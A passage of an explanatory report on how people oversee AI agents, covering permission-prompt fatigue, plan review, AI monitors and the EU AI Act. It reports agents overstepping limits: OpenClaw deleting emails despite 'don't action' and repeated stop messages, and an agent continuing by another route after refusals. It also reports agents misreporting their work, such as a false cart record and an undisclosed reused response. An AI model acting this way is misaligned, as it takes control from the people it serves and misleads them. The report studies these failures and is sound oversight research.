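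Asking for permission works only if people recognise a risky request when it appears. About a third of respondents said they skimmed requests, a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. People may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, and software that learns from past clicks could wrongly treat those approvals as signs of trust.

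Both surveys relied on volunteers. In the second, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for approval. (An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.)

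Users reject two plans in five, so at least some must be reading them rather than clicking "yes" to everything. A plan also gives users more to judge, because it shows where the work is going, while a prompt may show only one command out of context.

But the difference could arise even if people read plans no more closely than single prompts, because a plan contains many choices and one objection is enough to reject it. If a plan has 16 parts and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, the same as the rejection rate for single prompts, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%.

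Users may also reject a plan only because they want a change, such as one more test or a different file name. The plan may be sound, or it may contain a serious error that they overlooked. In the experiment with six everyday tasks, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. People who ask an agent for a plan may also like reading plans more than other users do.

Approving 97% of prompts isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless. If only three in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To find out how well people review, researchers would need to know whether the rejected plans and commands were worse than the approved ones.

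The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some shell commands (text commands to the computer) run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A user with a rule allowing Python gets no prompt even when a Python program is about to delete the wrong folder. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

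Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in which an automated reviewer checked the actions. Manual approval did not prevent all serious harm, but it may not explain the higher rate, because users chose how to work and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

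### Who makes the decisions

A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined which decisions people keep for themselves in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model processed each session, listed the meaningful decisions and classified each as the user's or the agent's. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

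On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is similar to a driver leaving the route to GPS, except that a driver normally chooses the whole destination, while these users left about 30% of the planning to the agent. The percentages give every decision equal weight, but an agent that makes one planning decision in ten can still ruin the work if that decision determines what counts as finished.

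The agent took an average of about ten actions per instruction. It took about eight before returning to the user when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. An agent that misread the goal could therefore take more actions before returning to the user in the sessions where it had the most say over the goal.

The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, which was separate from programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow and spotting a case the program handled wrongly. Each instruction led to about 12 actions in expert sessions, compared with five in novice sessions.

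Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if the user appeared to have achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. By this standard, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or above. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide much of the benefit.

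Experts also recovered more often from errors or failed attempts, with 15% of these sessions still ending in verified success, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of such sessions with no code written, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

These results suggest that people who know the subject can let an agent do more at a time and are better at correcting it when it goes wrong. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same conversation. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so someone may have looked like a novice partly because the session was going badly. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation, but these controls don't remove this problem.

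### Trips to places that don't exist

Usage records rarely show what happened after a session. News reports and first-hand accounts do, though only for a few cases.

Two tourists in Peru were heading to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which an AI tool had described to them. They showed the description to a local guide, Gongora Meza, who recognised that the name combined two unrelated places. According to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, which draws on the guide's interview with the BBC, the pair had spent nearly $160 to get to a rural road with no guide and no real destination. Gongora Meza warned that such mistakes are dangerous at 4,000 metres, where there is little oxygen and no phone signal.

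The tourists had let AI choose their destination, a choice that drivers using GPS usually make themselves. They still made the trip themselves and had time to look up the name on a map or ask a local before paying. But nothing in the confident description they had been given would have shown them that the canyon was invented. OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025) describes tourists as stranded in remote areas, but the OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so the guide's account is better evidence.

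Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN that a tour company had published an AI-generated article recommending Tasmania's Weldborough Hot Springs, which do not exist. Kristy Probert, who owns a nearby pub, said that 24 drivers on a trip from the mainland had made a detour to find them. The drivers had not asked an AI for anything themselves. Probert offered them free beer if they found the springs, but they did not return to the pub, according to Euronews (2026).

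These drivers lost some time, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone was hurt. They had less reason to be suspicious than the pair in Peru, because the advice came from a tour company and the article listed the invented springs alongside real ones. A web search might have led them back to the same article, which would have looked like confirmation. Calling the pub beforehand would have been a better check because its owner knew the area.

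### A stop command that didn't work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

Yue noticed quickly because the agent's commands were appearing in a chat on her phone. A screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It carried on, so she ran to its host computer to stop it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she lost hundreds of emails. If the agent only moved them to a trash folder, as the wording of one command suggests, she may have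 been able to restore them.

Yue had asked the agent only to review her emails and had kept the decision to delete for herself. She had clear evidence of the problem and several minutes to act, so the failure was more in stopping the agent than in noticing what it was doing. A driver can brake regardless of the navigation system, but Yue's messages went to the same agent that was deleting the emails, so they could stop it only if it obeyed.

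The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and Yue had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger. She said its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The test inbox had been too small to reveal this fault, so weeks of success on it were poor evidence that the workflow would work on the real one.

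In other cases the agent had an instruction but read it too broadly. Anthropic describes examples adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

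Refusing an action doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same result. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another method. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the user couldn't tell.

### Driverless cars on flooded and closed roads

A driverless car can take itself down the same kind of bad road that drivers with navigation systems face. It isn't an AI agent as defined here, but like one, it carries out its own plan.

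On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton (2026), in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. The car had detected the water but continued at a lower speed. On faster roads, the cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable, according to the US safety regulator's recall documents, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

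Here the company had delegated the whole drive, and nobody was aboard to look at the water. Unlike the map in the dirt track example, the car's sensors supplied the evidence needed, but the software still chose the wrong action, so more information about the road would not have been enough to fix the problem.

In another case, a passenger could see the danger but not act on it. Elliot Slade was riding on a California freeway with his fiancée when their Waymo drove into a construction zone. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. The car went through the cones and sped up, and a highway patrol car followed. The episode lasted about 20 seconds, and Slade felt "completely helpless" until the car stopped in a residential neighbourhood, according to Moneywise's *‘We’re going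 to die right here in the Waymo’*.

Like a driver using a navigation system, Slade had chosen the destination, but the car carried out the steps. A driver could have braked at the cones. Slade could see them too but had no brake, and 20 seconds is too short to explain the problem to a company representative.

Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after some entered freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November it issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of cars as 4,488. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*,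 California had barred the cars from state freeways a few days before the November recalls, and Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* counts 13 Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed construction zones between 11 April and 18 May 2026. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many closed lanes Waymo cars avoided, and comparing them with human drivers would require knowing how many drivers made the same mistake. The collection of GPS accidents lacks the same kind of data.

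The other cases are even harder to count. The Peru story became public because the tourists met a guide who later spoke to the BBC, and Yue's became public because she posted about it.

### Agents that shop and send email

Most of the usage evidence concerns programmers and one company's product. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample from its other customers, and Claude Code is mainly a programming tool. Programmers can test an agent's work before they release it and often restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually well suited to watching agents and stepping in. It adds that people may change how they supervise agents more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

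Agents are now spreading to people who have no such tests. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

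In Anthropic's sample of about a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share is probably much higher for an agent that mainly sends messages and makes purchases, although an unwanted purchase may be refundable.

New users may also skip the stage of approving each action. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers and teams, so that safe actions go ahead without a prompt. The experienced programmers in the February study had up to hundreds of sessions to learn what their agent does wrong before they let it run alone, while someone who starts with such an app today lets it run from the first session.

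## What has been tested to keep people able to step in

To step in, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, know enough to judge it, and have the time and means to act. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails and knew it was wrong, but her messages didn't stop it. The tourists in Peru could have turned back at any time, but they had no reason to think the canyon was invented.

To prevent harm, a user must notice the problem, judge it correctly, and still be able to act, so the chances of the three steps multiply. If half of all users notice a problem, half of those judge it correctly, and half of those can still act, only one in eight prevents the harm. Raising one of these chances from 50% to 100% doubles the result, but it achieves very little if another is close to zero. Most trials of remedies measure only one of the three steps, and some measure only whether people liked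 the remedy.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Many navigation devices start each trip with a warning to pay attention to the surroundings. Lin and colleagues describe such blanket warnings as ineffective, citing earlier research rather than a test of their own. This is probably partly because the warning is the same on every trip, so it gives the driver no information about the current one. Google's notice that walking routes might lack sidewalks had the same weakness.

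Lin and colleagues propose more specific warnings, such as the prompt to look outside when the measured position keeps disagreeing with the map.

Such a prompt would often be wrong, because small GPS errors are common. Suppose the car is on the rails in one of every 100,000 drives beside a railway, and the prompt appears in 99% of those cases but also, because of GPS errors, in one in 1,000 of the other drives. In 100,000 drives, the prompt would be right about once and wrong about 100 times. It would still be useful, because the chance that the car is on the rails would be about 1 in 100 when the prompt appears, up from 1 in 100,000, and that justifies a glance through the windscreen. But after many false alarms drivers might ignore it, much as pilots switched off cockpit alarms.

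Lin and colleagues also want route finders to take account of the vehicle and the weather. After 20 centimetres of rain in a day, a route finder would not send an ordinary car down a dirt road, so it would avoid the 30 km track in the first example even if that was the fastest route. After 20 centimetres of snow in freezing weather, it would recommend main roads, which get ploughed first.

But a weather rule works only if the map records the road's surface, and missing surface data was the original fault. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that map companies leave a road out of the network until they have good data on at least its surface and clearance height. In OpenStreetMap, that rule would remove most of the world's roads, including the only road to many homes.

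Another proposal is a separate mode for visitors. It would choose easy routes that favour highways and avoid complicated junctions, and it would switch off features such as restaurant search until the car stops. That might prevent some of the deaths in which the device distracted the driver. But the device would need a way to identify visitors, and if it used distance from home, it would probably have classified Philip Paxson as a local.

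All of these are proposals. Lin and colleagues derived them from accident reports and did not try them on drivers.

Users can miss problems because they turn to other things while an AI agent works. In the experiment with a side panel that lists an agent's unstated decisions, Pu and colleagues found that the 16 participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without the panel and 13% with it. They also felt more involved in what the agent was doing when they had the panel, but their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The researchers did not measure how many of the agent's mistakes participants caught, so it remains unclear how much the extra attention helped.

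Another approach is to have a second AI model read the agent's record and flag decisions for the user to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor was given only the part of the record before the objection and had to identify the decision and point to the evidence for it.

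Sun and colleagues compared monitors that read the raw record with monitors that read a reorganised version, which groups each action with the request behind it and the agent's response. Claude Sonnet 5 found at least one correct piece of evidence in 48 sessions with the raw record and in 60 with the reorganised one. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55 to 61, the highest count any model reached. A user relying on the best monitor would therefore get no correct evidence in about four cases out of ten. The raw record was also least useful when it was long, with three of the models averaging 67% on the shortest third of the records and 42% on the longest.

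The test includes only decisions that a user eventually noticed, so it doesn't measure how well monitors find the ones that everybody misses. In two other experiments, the researchers removed requirements from a project's documentation or changed what its code did in ways that still passed the project's existing tests. The reorganised record helped most models in those experiments too.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to a coding agent for five research tasks. In one, a new method seemed to beat an old one, but the monitor found that the two had been allowed different amounts of searching. In another, a check of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a saved response. Without the monitor, the agent disclosed neither problem. These examples show the kind of report a user could get, but the researchers did not measure how often users would read and act on such a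 report.

### Knowing enough to judge it

Some researchers have tried to make navigation systems that help people learn about the area as they travel. *Landmark-based navigation instructions improve incidental spatial knowledge acquisition in real-world environments* (Wunderlich and Gramann, 2021) compared standard directions with directions that also described landmarks at the turns. People who heard about the landmarks remembered more about places along the route, whether they watched a video of it or walked it. Those who walked still had an advantage two weeks later.

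Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking GPS navigation*, replaced spoken turns with a sound that seemed to come from the direction of the destination. People guided by the sound had to choose their own route, and they formed more accurate cognitive maps than people who followed turn-by-turn directions. Both remedies improve what people learn while still guiding them, but neither experiment tested whether people who had learned more would catch a wrong instruction.

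People may also supervise a machine better if they sometimes do its job. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people work in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally failed. At first, all the participants caught few of the failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the automation took over again, while the others had automation throughout. Those who had done the monitoring themselves caught significantly more failures afterward.

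This experiment is some of the best evidence for any remedy here, because it measured whether people caught a machine's failures. But it lasted only three half-hour sessions, and the participants were watching instruments. Reviewing an agent's plan requires different knowledge, and a person can't take over a booking agent's work for 10 minutes as neatly as they can take over a set of gauges.

Seeing a suggestion first can also shape how people judge the alternatives, as seems to have happened with some of the airline pilots rerouting flights around storms. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. They asked 199 people which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another they had to wait for its suggestion,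 and in a third they had to ask for it.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI gave an answer with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. The main comparison combined the three designs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing first. The much smaller experiment with a military planning program found no sign that planning first helped.

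Committing to an answer in advance is also harder when the task is long. Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but a traveller who first planned the whole trip to Lisbon would have done much of the agent's work.

Showing people more evidence has had disappointing results, though it is the most obvious way to help them judge an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display on 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, running on GPT-5, had answered questions by searching the web, and half of its answers were wrong. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant part of the record.

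Each person judged four answers with each display. The published averages are precise enough to work out the number of answers behind them:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

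People caught wrong answers faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they stopped rejecting right answers. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. With 12 people, the test could have missed a modest improvement in catching errors, but the results show no sign of one.

This may be because the new display took its information from the agent. It gave each requirement a green tick if the agent's own reasoning treated it as met, so if the agent was wrong, the tick was wrong too. The display repeated the agent's conclusions in a more convincing form, because a list of ticks looks like an independent check.

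Participants also tended to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent's method seemed reasonable. In an earlier round of the research, 12 other people who tried three summaries of the agent's work found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps, probably because a sensible sequence of steps can hide a mistake in one of them. To judge an answer, people need evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the museum's own price list.

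### Having the time and means to act

A user who recognises a bad plan still needs a way to change it before it does harm. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit before accepting. While the agent works, the user can pause it or take over its web browser, then hand control back. The software that runs the agents carries out the pause, so unlike Yue's attempts to stop her agent, it doesn't depend on the agent reading and obeying a message.

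Mozannar and colleagues first tested the prototype with an AI model playing the user. On 162 difficult questions, the agent completed 30.3% alone, 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question, and 42.6% with one that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model. The agent asked the user with the plans for help on only 10% of the questions, so a little well-timed help may improve results considerably.

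That probably overstates what help from real users would achieve. The well-informed simulated user knew how to solve every question and never got bored. It also supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the agent had none. The test shows that good advice improves the agent's work, but not that people would notice when the agent needs it.

Mozannar and colleagues then observed 12 people who used the prototype for three tasks at once. Most valued being able to edit the plan, though some found that the agent ignored their changes. One participant saw the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, said this defeated the point, then added, "I'm just gonna trust it." The participant could have fixed the problem but didn't think it was worth the trouble.

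Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report how well people did on the same three tasks, in what appear to be the same sessions. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent's record listed three added items, but only two were in the cart. The participant had read the record and believed it. The controls clearly weren't enough to prevent these errors, but because everyone had the same controls, the study can't show whether they prevented others.

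Several participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, for example about their budget before it recommended restaurants. Two wanted it to ask all its questions at once. These preferences support asking the traveller to Lisbon about delays before booking, but they don't show whether questions prevent bad outcomes.

### When to pause

A pause button doesn't tell anyone when to press it. In a small study of existing agents by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said that being able to take control still left them unsure when to check. In the researchers' main experiment, having the agent stop for checks saved time overall, but the benefit depended on when the agent made its mistake:

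| When the mistake happened | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early in the task | about 29% less |
| In the middle | about 2% less |
| Late in the task | 4.5% more |

In one simulation, participants could mark the step where an agent went wrong, and the agent would redo everything after it. Checking early prevented more wasted work, and each check before the end was 38% quicker than a check at the end because people had fewer steps to review. Most trials contained exactly one mistake, whereas in real use someone may check many times and find nothing.

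People also misjudged where checks were needed. They expected simple jobs, such as filling a shopping cart, to need fewer checks, but agents often failed at them. An agent that asks for checks based on its actual error rate may therefore annoy users even when it is right to ask.

If nobody stops an agent in time, going back to an earlier point may still help. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that saves the state of a team of agents before each message. A user can return to an earlier message, rewrite it, and let the agents continue from there. Eight people experienced with language models each used it for 30 minutes to correct a failed web search. The researchers gave them a list of what had gone wrong, so the participants didn't have to find the errors themselves.

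Only two of the eight participants got the agents to produce the right answer. Participants still liked the tool, and rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 on average. Some asked the browsing agent to visit three websites at once, but it could handle only one task per instruction. To correct an agent, a person may therefore need to know how it works as well as what it did wrong. The experiment used two questions the agents were known to fail, so it probably underestimates how often the tool would help with easier problems.

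As Epperson and colleagues point out, going back also can't undo what an agent has done in the outside world, such as sending an email. The user has to confirm such steps beforehand.

Mozannar and colleagues built a version of this into their prototype, labelling each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button is sometimes irreversible, so a separate AI model judges whether each click needs approval.

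Participants approved of the agent asking for confirmation before it made payments or sent emails, but half thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. The study doesn't show whether people read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In Yan's experiment with the simulated day of errands, people who got fewer requests were no stricter about them.

### Should people approve more actions or fewer?

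One response to these results is to bring people in more often, and the time saved by early checks gives some support to this. The opposing view is that approving routine actions is close to worthless, so software should do it and leave people to review plans and irreversible steps. Anthropic takes this position for its coding agent. Its strongest evidence comes from the experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command, because the company ran its automated check on the same commands:

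| | Testers blocked it | Testers approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The software missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Adding the testers as a second layer would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall catch rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the software may also have been harder for people to recognise.

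On this evidence, asking people to approve every command adds very little protection against dangerous commands. The experiment is less informative about harmless-looking actions that serve a misread goal. An automated check can compare an action with the request. In one case at Anthropic, someone had asked for permission to read billing data, and the check blocked the agent from giving itself full administrative control. But buying an €80 flight through Madrid matches a request for a cheap ticket, and only the traveller knows how much missing the wedding would matter.

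Software that checks an agent's actions also makes mistakes. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test its checking software with artificial attacks, and improvements made during the testing cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user.

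In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue against leaving routine work to software because people who rarely need to intervene lose the skill and awareness they need to do so. Psychologists have called this an irony of automation since 1983. If it applies here, a person who reviews only the rare, difficult cases will be badly prepared for them.

The paper recommends interfaces that slow users down at important moments and help them regain an overview, rather than simply more permission prompts, which it says wear people out. It also advises organisations to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them so that nobody reviews for too long, and ensure they keep practising their own work. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them. It treats the loss of skill as better established than the research on GPS suggests, though the flight-simulator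 experiment supports its advice on practice.

The two sides therefore agree that clicking "approve" all day is bad oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major companies have independently moved beyond approve-or-reject prompts and now let people review plans, change proposed actions and redirect an agent during a task. Some agents also point out uncertainty or irreversible steps. Amazon's system, for example, can ask for a simple yes or hand an action back for the user to edit. These features show what companies think will work, but not how well they work.

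The main disagreement is about what people do with the attention they save when they have fewer routine prompts to answer. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they are at least willing to object to plans. But people may also spend the saved time on email.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would approve every action, the second would approve only plans and irreversible steps, and the third would do the same as the second but also do an occasional routine task themselves. The researchers would then plant errors in the plans and irreversible steps and count how many each group stopped in time. If the second group stopped more than the first, that would suggest that approving fewer actions lets people pay more attention to plans and irreversible steps. If the third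 stopped more than the second, that would support Mitchell and colleagues' view that practice helps.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene, and the text adopted in 2024 mentions a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. A typed request that an agent can ignore would probably not be enough.

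These duties cover noticing, judging and acting, but the Act sets no standard for how often an overseer must succeed. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could give its staff clear information, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the staff might still miss most of the dangerous actions.

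Article 14 does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules will apply from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

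A company whose agent sorts job applications will therefore have to provide for human oversight from the end of 2027. An agent that books a flight to a wedding probably doesn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require a stop button.
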